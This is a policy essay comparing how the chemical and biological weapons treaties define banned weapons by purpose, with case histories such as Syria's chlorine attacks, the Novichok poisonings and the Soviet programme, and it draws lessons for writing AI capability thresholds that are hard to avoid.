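Together, the ban on toxic chemicals and this exemption make up the general purpose criterion. *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological weapons, stresses that the treaty prohibits by default. The treaty does not list forbidden purposes, so a state cannot evade the ban by coming up with a purpose the drafters did not anticipate.

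In a statement printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996), law professor Abram Chayes, biologist Matthew Meselson, and R. Justin Smith considered a state with a stockpile of howitzer shells filled with tear gas. The shells have no industrial or medical use. A few might help train troops to operate in a contaminated area, but that would not require a stockpile. Police have no legitimate use for howitzers. The shells are therefore chemical weapons, and the state must declare and destroy them even if it has never fired one.

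The conditions on type and quantity thus let outsiders infer purpose from what they can see. If a country's hospitals use 5 kg of an anaesthetic a year and its government holds 5 tonnes, that is a thousand years' supply, and outsiders could doubt that it was for patients without seeing any secret documents.

Some American officials had argued that the treaty's only restriction on tear gas was a clause in Article I that forbids its use as a method of warfare. On their reading, a state could lawfully stockpile howitzer shells filled with tear gas as long as it did not fire them in a war. Chayes and his colleagues replied that the definition of a toxic chemical includes anything that causes "temporary incapacitation", as tear gas does. The text supports them, because the drafters would hardly have needed to list riot control among the permitted purposes if tear gas were outside the definition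 of a chemical weapon.

### Why negotiators chose purpose

As early as 1922, experts had concluded that other ways of defining chemical weapons were unworkable. According to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a subcommittee on chemical warfare at the Washington naval conference found that nobody could stop research that might discover new war gases, and that nobody could restrict the manufacture of particular gases because industry used more and more of them. The members also rejected limits based on the kind of gas or its effects. They decided that the only practical rule was to protect cities and other large groups of civilians, which would leave armies free to gas one another. The American delegation overruled its own experts and persuaded the conference to ban the use of gas entirely, but the treaty never took effect.

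Technical committees of the League of Nations later found a better answer to the same difficulty by proposing to regulate a chemical's purpose rather than the chemical itself. The idea first appeared in full in a draft treaty at the disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934. The conference failed, but negotiators reused the idea in the biological weapons treaty of 1972.

The negotiators of the chemical treaty tried using numerical toxicity thresholds. According to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), the draft at the end of 1989 sorted toxic chemicals into three categories, such as "super-toxic lethal", partly by the dose that killed half of a group of test animals. Scientists had measured toxicity in different ways, so the negotiators also had to agree on a standard test. Even then, they thought they might have to move the cut-off to include mustard gas in the most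 dangerous category. A definition that has to be adjusted to cover a known weapon is unlikely to reliably cover unknown ones. The final Article II contains no toxicity figures.

Binary weapons caused a longer argument. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted the definition to name them, partly because the United States was building them. The United States replied that the general definition already covered them. Bernauer pointed out that relying on lists would be difficult here because, as chemistry advanced, the two components might become less toxic and might even be substances in wide commercial use that no treaty could ban. He thought the general purpose criterion would apply in the last resort. The final text mentions binary components only as an example of a precursor, so the ban does not depend on whether a component fits a special definition.

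Defining chemical weapons by purpose also suited the chemical industry, because a ban on every substance that could poison somebody would have stopped much of the world's manufacturing. A short list of banned substances would have left many usable weapons legal. Under the general purpose criterion, a plastics company can buy phosgene by the tonne, but an army can't lawfully have any for use in shells.

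### What the Schedules are for

Under a ban based on purpose, inspectors have no obvious place to start, because tens of thousands of chemicals are toxic and nearly all of them are in ordinary use. The Schedules narrow the search. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) described the listed chemicals as those "identified for monitoring", and the final text refers to "the application of verification measures". OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

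Being on a list is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a chemical to be a weapon. A laboratory may keep a small amount of ricin for cancer research, even though ricin is on Schedule 1. Chlorine is a chemical weapon when a barrel of it is dropped on a village, although it is on no Schedule.

The annex has guidelines for deciding which list a chemical belongs on. For Schedule 1, members must take three things into account:

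- whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon;
- whether it otherwise poses a high risk because it meets "one or more" of three conditions: it closely resembles a chemical already on Schedule 1, it is toxic enough and otherwise suitable to be a weapon, or it can serve as the ingredient in the last step of making a Schedule 1 chemical;
- whether it has little or no permitted use.

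The words "one or more" make the middle part disjunctive, so a newly invented poison with an unfamiliar structure can qualify through its toxicity, and a harmless ingredient can qualify through what it can be used to make. The word "otherwise" allows a chemical to be listed even if nobody has ever used it as a weapon. Members must weigh the three main considerations rather than require all of them or accept any one as enough, which leaves room for judgement and bargaining.

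Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with progressively more legitimate uses, and the criteria for each schedule use a different verb to mark the difference in risk. The properties of a Schedule 1 chemical "would" enable someone to use it as a weapon, those of a Schedule 2 chemical "could", and those of a Schedule 3 chemical "might".

Cut-offs then determine which sites a member must report and which ones inspectors may visit routinely. The amounts in the table are per site per year.

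| Chemicals | Report above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, for medicine or research | 100 grams | Any site that must report |
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

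Each member may also have no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, whatever the permitted purpose. Members generally do not have to report a mixture that contains 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor.

Negotiators set some of these figures by compromise as much as by chemistry. According to the chairman's note, some delegates wanted "deep and narrow" inspections, others preferred "broad and shallow" ones, and others wanted none beyond Schedule 3. The note also records that delegates dropped three chemicals from Schedule 3 in a trade over which chemicals should be on Schedule 2. They removed botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, from the lists because most of them thought two other toxins were enough to show that the treaty covered toxins.

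A cut-off set by bargaining would be a serious weakness if it determined what counts as a chemical weapon. Suppose a factory makes 25 tonnes of phosgene a year for an army that intends to put it in shells. The factory is below the 30-tonne cut-off for Schedule 3 chemicals such as phosgene, so its government does not have to report it and inspectors will not routinely visit. All 25 tonnes are still banned as chemical weapons, although staying below the cut-off makes them harder to find.

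### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. In April 2014, before all of these had been removed, reports emerged that helicopters were dropping barrels of chlorine on villages in the north. Later that year, an OPCW mission confirmed that chlorine had been used repeatedly as a weapon. In 2016, a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations attributed three chlorine attacks to Syrian government forces.

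Chlorine arguably belongs on Schedule 3 under the guidelines, since armies have used it as a weapon and industry makes it in large commercial quantities. The Trench gives two reasons why it isn't listed. No negotiator believed that anyone would choose chlorine as a weapon again, and the world produces more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, too much for any inspection system. Chlorine is also not an organic chemical, so even the last row of the table doesn't cover it.

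Under the general purpose criterion, it made no legal difference that chlorine was missing from the lists. Syria denied carrying out the attacks. It could not plausibly have admitted dropping chlorine and then argued that chlorine was allowed. When the wording leaves no gap, a government accused of a violation has to admit the facts or dispute them, and investigators can test a factual denial in a way that they can't test a strained interpretation.

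However, the criterion did little to prevent the attacks, because the chlorine's purpose became obvious only when the barrels were dropped. A government may hold chlorine to purify water, and an attack needs very little by comparison. If one barrel held 100 kg, it would be one part in 550 million of the world's annual output. The condition about quantities is useful for howitzer shells but almost useless for a chemical that cities store in bulk.

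Even then, it took a long time to establish who was responsible. An attack on Douma killed 43 people in April 2018, but OPCW investigators did not formally attribute it to the Syrian air force until January 2023. OPCW members had imposed a mild penalty for earlier uses of the banned weapons on civilians, suspending Syria's voting rights in 2021.

### Novichoks and the out-of-date list

Pearson (2002), reporting on a workshop of 41 specialists and officials in *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, wrote that the treaty's prohibitions covered all toxic chemicals intended for a forbidden purpose and that the Schedules "never could be" comprehensive. None of the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed towards the end of the Cold War, was on the Schedules when the treaty took effect. Some people thought this left a gap in the ban, a perception Pearson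 called incorrect.

The question became urgent in March 2018, when someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A woman who came into contact with the discarded poison later died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The attack violated the treaty as it stood, because attempted murder is not a permitted purpose.

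Leaving Novichoks off Schedule 1 did weaken oversight. A laboratory making a few kilograms of one had no specific duty to report it, and the strict limits on Schedule 1 stocks and transfers did not apply. In November 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add Novichoks and some related agents to Schedule 1, partly on the basis of a Russian proposal. This was the first change to the Schedules since the treaty took effect 22 years earlier, and it came more than a year and a half after the Salisbury attack.

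The additions took effect in June 2020. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another nerve agent of the same kind. The OPCW found that it resembled two of the newly listed groups but was not on the list. It is unknown whether the poisoners chose an unlisted variant on purpose, but doing so would have given them little legal advantage, whereas a purely list-based treaty would not have covered the agent at all.

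The drafters had expected the lists to be easier to update than this. According to Bernauer, they kept the lists separate from Article II partly because changing a list would be less cumbersome than amending the treaty. Members can change the Schedules without the ratification that an ordinary amendment requires. But they still have to agree, and by listing a new poison they also reveal to the world that it is worth making.

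### The law-enforcement clause

The general purpose criterion is only as strong as its list of permitted purposes. Most are easy to defend, but law enforcement was the hardest case because police forces around the world use tear gas and few governments were willing to give it up.

Bernauer noted that armies had used irritants such as tear gas as a "force multiplier" to make other weapons more effective, as the United States did in Vietnam, and that some delegations feared escalation to deadlier chemicals. The chairman's note warned of a "grey area" in which nobody could distinguish real chemical weapons from supposedly non-lethal ones. Delegates came close to agreement only in the last week of negotiations. They prohibited riot control agents as a method of warfare but allowed them for law enforcement.

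The compromise left open whose law may be enforced, and where, and whether police may use only riot control agents. Article II defines these agents narrowly, as unlisted chemicals that rapidly cause irritation or disabling effects which disappear soon after exposure ends. But the permitted purpose is law enforcement "including" domestic riot control, so there must be some law enforcement that isn't riot control. OpenAI's High cyber threshold also uses "including", and it is similarly unclear what else the threshold covers.

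In 1996, Chayes, Meselson and Smith proposed limiting "law enforcement" to what international law already allows, mainly a state acting on its own territory, and excluding anything that amounted to a method of warfare. They also argued that a chemical was of a type consistent with law enforcement only if it met the definition of a riot control agent, with an exception for court-ordered executions. Governments did not adopt these guidelines.

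In September 2002 the participants in Pearson's workshop worried that work on "non-lethal" chemicals could seriously erode the treaty. A month later, about 40 armed Chechens took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre and threatened to blow it up. After three days Russian forces pumped an incapacitating chemical through the ventilation system and stormed the building. The chemical worked in that the hostage-takers did not set off their bombs, but it also killed more than 120 hostages, many of whom might have lived with better medical care. Russia's health minister said the chemical was based on fentanyl, a powerful anaesthetic. British government scientists later found two drugs of that type on survivors' clothing and in a survivor's urine.

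Russia had a respectable legal argument. Rescuing hostages in its own capital was law enforcement in any ordinary sense, the drugs were not on any Schedule, and the treaty does not expressly limit police to tear gas. The opposing argument is that a permitted purpose was not enough, because the exemption has two other conditions. Under this argument, a chemical that stops people breathing is not of a type consistent with rescuing them, and its effects do not disappear soon after exposure.

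The second argument is better, because the drafters would have had little reason to define riot control agents so carefully if police could use any poison. But it depends on an inference, and the OPCW never ruled on it. Russian officials were probably not trying to get around the ban when they used the mixture, since they had to choose among terrible options. The preparation is more troubling, because somebody must have developed the mixture and a way to spread it before the crisis, and both would have been useful in war.

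The members took 19 years to respond formally to the dispute. In December 2021 they decided, by 85 votes to 10, with Russia voting against, that using aerosolised chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The exemption requires a permitted purpose, so in the majority's view a state that stocks such aerosols for its police now has chemical weapons.

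The decision applies only to chemicals that act on the central nervous system, and only when the user spreads them as an aerosol. It does not cover a dart carrying the same drug, though that drug must still meet all three conditions of the exemption. One practical reason for the limit is that a dart delivers a known dose to one person, while nobody can control how much each person breathes in a crowded theatre. Because the decision only removes a permission, a state gains less by staying outside it than it would by staying outside a ban. A state that voted against the decision may deny that it is bound, since the members adopted it as an understanding without amending the treaty.

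### Counting chemicals and judging purposes

Lists make routine enforcement possible. A customs officer can check a shipment against a Schedule, and a factory manager can tell whether this year's output exceeds a cut-off, but neither can check intentions this way. The treaty's trade rules depend on the Schedules for this reason. UNIDIR's *The CWC Review Conference* (2002), a journal issue from the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with non-members at all. The rules for Schedules 2 and 3 came into force in stages and relied partly on end-use certificates, which give officials a written record of the buyer's stated purpose.

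Inspectors also tend to look for listed chemicals. Even at plants that make only unlisted ones, one of their stated aims is to verify that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present. A plant making an unlisted nerve agent could pass that test. Pearson's workshop heard of an "unfortunate trend" towards narrowing the treaty's scope during its first five years, and wanted members to recognise that Schedule 1 did not define that scope. The Trench observes that Russia tends to stress the Schedules over the general purpose criterion, which influences its position on chlorine.

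A ban based on purpose can cover newly developed chemicals, but purpose is harder to prove than presence on a list, especially before anyone has used the weapon. The treaty's main tool for suspicious cases is the challenge inspection, which any member can request at any site in another member's territory. Under the 1992 draft, the OPCW's executive council could block an inspection only by a three-quarters majority, and only if the request was frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. The inspected state had to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. This shifts part of the burden of proof to the state that holds the chemicals, as a conjunctive exemption should. Yet no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Accusing another government strains relations, and the accuser may have to reveal how it knows.

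The general purpose criterion also needs national laws to enforce it, because the treaty binds states and most chemicals belong to companies. If a country's criminal law copies only the Schedules, someone could make an unlisted poison for terrorists without committing a chemical weapons offence. Pearson therefore urged members to write the criterion into their own legislation, and noted that many had yet to report any such laws.

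Still, a definition based on purpose can lead states to disclose weapons without inspectors having to guess what a chemical is for. States must declare everything that Article II defines as a chemical weapon, whether or not it is on the Schedules. According to UNIDIR, four members had declared stockpiles by late 2002, and two of them, India and South Korea, had never officially acknowledged having any before. They might have declared the same weapons if the duty had covered only listed chemicals, since the well-known agents were on the Schedules. But a state with an unlisted agent could then have omitted it without making a false declaration.

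## Why does the biological weapons ban have no list?

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, two decades before the chemical treaty, and took effect in March 1975. It now has 189 members. It bans weapons by purpose, as the chemical treaty does, but it has no Schedules listing what members must report and no inspectors to check on them. Its history is therefore a good test of how well purpose-based wording works without either.

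### What Article I bans

Under Article I, reproduced in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain two kinds of thing:

- biological agents and toxins, if they are "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, including prophylactic and protective ones;
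- weapons and other equipment designed for delivering them in war or for some other hostile purpose.

"Prophylactic" refers to medical work such as vaccination, and "protective" to equipment such as masks and detectors. Neither word allows a state to keep anthrax bombs to deter an enemy, but a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine. The ban also does not expressly cover research, because the earliest stage of work it forbids is development.

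Read literally, the phrase "of types and in quantities" in Article I bans only agents whose type and quantity both lack a justification. A state with tonnes of anthrax could then argue that the ban did not apply because vaccine makers use that type of agent. No government appears to have relied on that reading. Under the accepted reading, an agent is illegal if either its type or its quantity doesn't fit a permitted purpose, so Article I works like the chemical treaty's conjunctive exemption. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of the analyst Richard Guthrie's reports on the treaty's meetings, gives this reading. When the US Congress made unjustified possession a crime in 2001, it avoided the problem by writing "of a type or in a quantity".

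### Why the drafters left out lists and inspectors

In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. The United States renounced these weapons the following year, and in 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand that one treaty cover both chemical and biological weapons.

The negotiators could not simply put anthrax on a list of banned agents, because it occurs naturally in cattle, and vets and vaccine makers have to work with it. A list would also have omitted any agents biologists developed later.

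The ban left out inspectors for partly technical and partly political reasons. Much the same equipment can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and a small plant may be enough, so Western governments doubted that inspections would work. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. Many military planners also considered germs slow and unpredictable as weapons, so a ban that nobody could check seemed less risky.

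Britain's draft would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a state had used biological weapons. The final text instead lets a member take its suspicions to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. No member had done so by the time of the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996). Russia was the first, in 2022, with allegations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. The Council rejected its proposal for an investigation. The treaty's only permanent staff work in a small support unit in Geneva. In the *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022), members agreed to add one post to the unit.

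### New biology, same words

In 1972 scientists were only beginning to join DNA from different organisms. They have since built poliovirus from its published sequence, reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus and used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. Article I covers hostile work with all of these techniques, and members have never had to amend it. The ban also covers known and novel agents equally, whereas the AI companies' biological thresholds depend on the difference between them.

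In the treaty's original text, the words "whatever their origin or method of production" come directly after "toxins", so a strict reader could say that they do not describe living agents. The BWC Review Conference settled this in 1996 by declaring that the treaty "unequivocally covers" all agents and toxins, natural or artificial, and their components. It added that Article I applies to genetic engineering and to any applications of genome studies. In 2006 members declared the treaty "comprehensive in its scope", as quoted in a document of the BWC Seventh Review Conference (2011).

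These declarations are useful, but the ban does not depend on them. Members failed to agree on a final declaration in 2022, and no new agent became legal as a result. If Article I had been a list, the same disagreement could have left it out of date for years. Formally amending the treaty would be little easier, because an amendment binds only the members that accept it, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group.

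### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official sponsors, along with Britain and the United States, but it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined. Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s, supposedly to develop vaccines and other civilian products, did much of the work. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and one plant in Kazakhstan could reportedly make about 300 tonnes of anthrax if mobilised for war.

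In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no right to visit the site. The main facts emerged only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

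The Soviet violation is usually blamed on a failure of verification rather than of the definition, and most of the evidence supports this. Any sensible list would have included anthrax, plague and smallpox, so the Soviet Union would have broken a list-based ban too. Soviet officials also didn't rely on a clever reading of Article I. They lied about what their laboratories were doing, which would have been unnecessary if they had thought the wording allowed it.

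But the definition did make the lie easier to maintain. A state may grow anthrax to make vaccines, so learning that a Soviet laboratory was growing it gave an outsider little evidence of a violation. A list would have helped with verification. If members had also been required to declare every site that worked with listed agents, an undeclared site would have been a violation whatever its purpose. The chemical treaty uses its Schedules in this way.

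Inspections might not have been enough either. In January 1991, after Pasechnik's defection, British and American specialists visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment that looked excessive for civilian work, including chambers for testing airborne germs. Their hosts replied that the work was defensive, and a defensive programme may need such a chamber to test a vaccine. The visitors left convinced that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme, but they had known what to look for because of Pasechnik. Russia agreed in 1992 to allow further visits, including to military sites, but never opened its main military laboratories. The United States still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

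Visits can also reassure. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, said he had believed that the United States was cheating too. In December 1991 he joined a return visit to American sites and found no offensive programme. He emigrated to the United States the following year.

### The protocol talks, 1995 to 2001

After the Cold War, members tried to add the missing inspections. Government experts studied possible measures in 1992 and 1993, and in September 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members. From 1995 the group negotiated a protocol, a further treaty that would have required members to declare certain sites and accept visits to them.

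Russia wanted the protocol to include agreed definitions, lists of agents and threshold quantities, and it raised the subject repeatedly, for instance in its *Terms and definitions* (January 1999) and *Article 2, (Definitions) and criteria* (June 1999). Its case was reasonable, because the group's mandate mentioned both lists and thresholds, and a government about to admit inspectors to its military laboratories would want to know in advance what counted as a violation.

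Western governments feared that the definitions would narrow Article I. Article I would have remained alongside them, so a state accused under its broad wording could have cited the narrower definitions in its defence. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Proposals for further consideration by the Chairman and Friends of the Chair* (1999) has headings for lists, equipment and thresholds, all in square brackets, which mark text that diplomats have not agreed.

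Another draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group contains a bracketed definition of a biological weapon as one "specifically designed to cause disease, death, harm and incapacitate" people, animals or plants. Read literally, the definition would have covered only weapons designed to do all of these things. A flask of natural anthrax isn't designed to do anything, so its owner could have argued that it wasn't a weapon. The flask might still have qualified, because the draft then lists what the term covers in words close to Article I.

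Threshold quantities were riskier. Suppose the protocol had set a threshold of 5 grams for some bacterium. A state with 4 grams and no peaceful use for them would be violating Article I, but it could say it was below the agreed limit. A limit on quantity is also less useful in biology than in chemistry, because microbes reproduce. Ten doublings turn a gram into about a kilogram, and many bacteria can double in under an hour in good conditions. A limit makes more sense for toxins, which don't reproduce.

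Members could have reduced the danger by using lists only to decide what each state had to declare, as in the chemical treaty. The group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, took broadly this approach in the 210-page compromise text he presented on 30 March 2001. Rissanen reports in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* that the next session ended in May with applause and "some sense of accomplishment". Still, the fear of narrowing had some basis, since specialists soon complained that governments were treating the chemical Schedules as if they defined the ban.

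In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said no redrafting would make it acceptable. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and could expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. The talks then collapsed. Negotiators had spent a great deal of time disputing definitions, but the United States objected to the inspections and declarations themselves.

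Russia later tried to revive the project. According to The Trench's *Days of Future Past*, it asked members whether they would support a protocol based on the 1994 mandate even if some states stayed out, and had received 28 replies by late July of that year. The United States has said it would oppose any new call that ignored the problems of 2001, many of which may have got worse, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

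### The working group in 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members created a working group to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty, "including possible legally-binding measures". The group decides by consensus, so any member can block its report.

By late August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report's text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But agreement on each paragraph is provisional, and no member has to keep to it if the whole report fails. The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December, according to UNODA.

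The scope of verification has been one of the hardest questions. In February the United States proposed that a future verification group focus on Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Other delegations wanted to include more of the treaty, in some cases its promise of scientific cooperation. In August the Dutch facilitator found a compromise that borrowed the 1972 wording of Article I, and delegates accepted almost all of that part of the text, though they could agree on little else.

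Other disputes are still open. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States raised questions about the term "legally-binding" and that Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions. CBW Events had earlier reported that Russia halted a plan for a special conference in 2025 to adopt some of the measures early. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a deep disagreement over export controls. Some states want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others want to keep the right to refuse a sale.

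Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even with agreement, the draft would only have the 2027 review conference set up another group to discuss compliance and verification, so inspections would be years away at best.

### Lists around the treaty

Governments and companies have meanwhile built lists of their own, mostly to decide who may obtain dangerous material.

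The Australia Group is an informal arrangement, begun in 1985, among 42 countries and the European Union. Its members agree on lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment that exporters may sell only with a licence. The equipment list sets technical thresholds, such as a minimum size for fermenters (tanks for growing microbes). A buyer could try to stay below that size by ordering several smaller tanks. The group therefore also expects its members to require a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, or the government warns, that they are meant for weapons. This purpose-based rule resembles the one that the missile exporters added in 1993 and has the same weakness.

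The United States controls possession as well as trade. In 1995 an American obtained plague bacteria by post without a good reason to have them, and Congress responded by regulating transfers of the most dangerous agents. After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to laboratories that hold these agents without transferring them. These "select agent" rules now cover about 60 agents and toxins. Laboratories must register, and the FBI checks their staff. Small amounts of some toxins are exempt, but small amounts of living microbes are not. Controlling access has limits, since the FBI concluded that an army scientist authorised to work with anthrax had sent the letters.

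Companies that make DNA to order use a different kind of list. Many compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and look more closely at the customer if they find a match. Screening catches a dangerous order before the customer receives the DNA, but its success depends on how closely the order resembles a sequence in the database.

In October 2025, researchers led by a team at Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening software no longer recognised them. Software providers then updated their products, which caught far more of the redesigned proteins but not all of them. The researchers did not make the proteins, so the study does not show how many would have worked. The treaty still bans a redesigned toxin with no peaceful justification, just as it bans the natural one, because Article I does not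 require a toxin to resemble a known one.

| Control | If the item is listed | If it is not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | Exporter needs a licence | Licence still needed if the exporter knows, or the government warns, that it is for weapons |
| US select agent rules | Laboratory must register, and staff must pass checks | No registration, but unjustified possession is still a crime |
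| DNA order screening | Company examines the order and the customer | Order normally goes ahead unless the customer raises concerns |

All three lists can go out of date, but a missing entry does less harm in the first two cases because a rule about purpose still applies to whatever the list leaves out. In DNA screening, a company may also ask an unfamiliar customer what the order is for, but it usually can do little to check the answer.

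### What a purpose test needs

Iraq's weapons programme shows that a purpose test can achieve much more when outsiders have access to the facts. Iraq signed the treaty in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. The Security Council then required it to give up its biological weapons and sent inspectors with wide powers. Iraq admitted only to a small research programme and said its main production plant made animal feed.

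The inspectors asked foreign suppliers what Iraq had bought and learned that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the imports would have lasted them almost 200 years, but the medium keeps for only about five. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. The following month, after a senior official defected, it admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with them.

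Growth medium is harmless, and no list of pathogens would have included it. The mismatch between the quantity and the stated purpose exposed the programme. To find it, the inspectors needed an estimate of legitimate demand, records that Iraq did not control, and the authority to demand an explanation. The treaty provides none of these. Members exchange information each year about matters such as their high-security laboratories, but nobody checks it, and many members have often failed to submit it.

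A purpose test also needs somebody to settle honest disagreements. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, filled with harmless material, to learn how well it would work. The American government said the project was defensive. Critics replied that Article I bans weapons designed to deliver germs, and that this ban, unlike the one on the agents themselves, has no express exception for protective work. The government answered that a copy built to study a threat was not designed "for hostile purposes". Both readings are plausible. The United States would very probably have rejected the same explanation from Iraq, and no independent body existed to judge both countries by the same standard.

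Requiring a holder to justify itself can condemn one that has complied. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, but it had kept few records. In the months before the 2003 invasion, American and British officials treated the material Iraq could not account for as evidence that it still had weapons. Investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed them when it said it had. Few governments had believed Iraq because it had lied for years. But this kind of test also requires time, and the inspectors who returned in late 2002 had found no weapons and had asked for more time.

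## How should a threshold be written so that it is hard to avoid?

Definitions based on purpose have kept the chemical and biological bans up to date, but they don't carry over directly to capability thresholds. An army and a plastics company may buy the same phosgene, and whether the treaty prohibits it depends on what each intends to do with it. An AI company offers the same model to millions of users. The company rarely intends any harm, so a rule about its purpose would almost never apply, and nobody can check every user's purpose in advance. A threshold therefore has to be based on what the model could do for any user.

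### How far the treaties are a guide

Other features of the treaties transfer better. A drafter doesn't need to judge anyone's intentions to cover things by default, join alternatives with "or", and make the holder justify an exemption.

The larger difference is that treaty members bind one another. Russia can't change the chemical weapons ban alone, whereas an AI company writes and interprets its own rule and can amend it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that even under the California law, a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy.

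A company can also avoid a duty by rewriting the rule, which limits how much good drafting can achieve. In the earlier example, the company would lose 5 by avoiding the "and" trigger and 75 by avoiding the "or" trigger. If it could instead rewrite its policy and lose 30 through bad publicity, switching from "and" to "or" would raise the smallest loss from avoidance only to 30. Better wording could not raise that loss further unless rewriting the policy also became harder.

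In some ways, though, a company is easier to hold to a promise than a country. Governments hesitate to accuse one another, as the unused challenge inspections show, but an attorney general who sues a company has less to lose and can ask a court for penalties. Violations are still hard to discover. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so California has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. Western governments similarly depended on a defector to learn about the Soviet germ programme.

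### Thresholds for outcomes and risks

The nearest AI counterpart to a purpose test is a threshold that refers to the harm itself. In an outcome-based threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, the company names outcomes it would consider intolerable and scenarios in which someone misuses a model to cause them. Testers then assess whether the model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. Meta's 2025 framework took this approach.

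Such a threshold doesn't depend on which capability the attacker uses, just as the chemical ban doesn't depend on which chemical a state puts in its shells. But the company tests only the scenarios it has thought of, so in practice the threshold again depends on a list. One remedy is to make the outcomes binding and treat the scenarios as examples, roughly as the chemical treaty does with its Schedules. Drafters should also leave out "uniquely", since it lets a company excuse one dangerous model by pointing to another.

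A risk threshold limits risk directly instead of specifying scenarios. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Such a rule is hard to avoid because it has few conditions that a model could fail to meet. A limit on expected harm would cover the model in the earlier example that tripled the number of cyberattacks without making the criminals more skilful. It would also let the company choose its safeguards, which Koessler and colleagues consider an advantage because nobody yet knows which ones work best.

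Other industries have used such limits for decades. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Engineers can work with these figures because they know a lot about how reactors fail, but AI has no comparable record. If catastrophes came at random and at a constant rate, a company would need about 3,000 years without one to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below 1 in 1,000.

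In practice the company would have to rely on expert judgement. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and reasonable experts put the risk anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The company can comply by choosing experts whose estimates fall below the limit. A risk threshold therefore replaces arguments about conditions with an argument about one number, which outsiders may find even harder to check.

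For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions on the capability thresholds. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to work out which safety measures are adequate. Publishing the risk limit would also help outsiders criticize a capability threshold's conditions. If OpenAI had published the level of risk behind its biological threshold, a reader could ask whether a model that gave trained experts help with known pathogens would exceed it. OpenAI would then have to justify the gap in its threshold in terms of risk.

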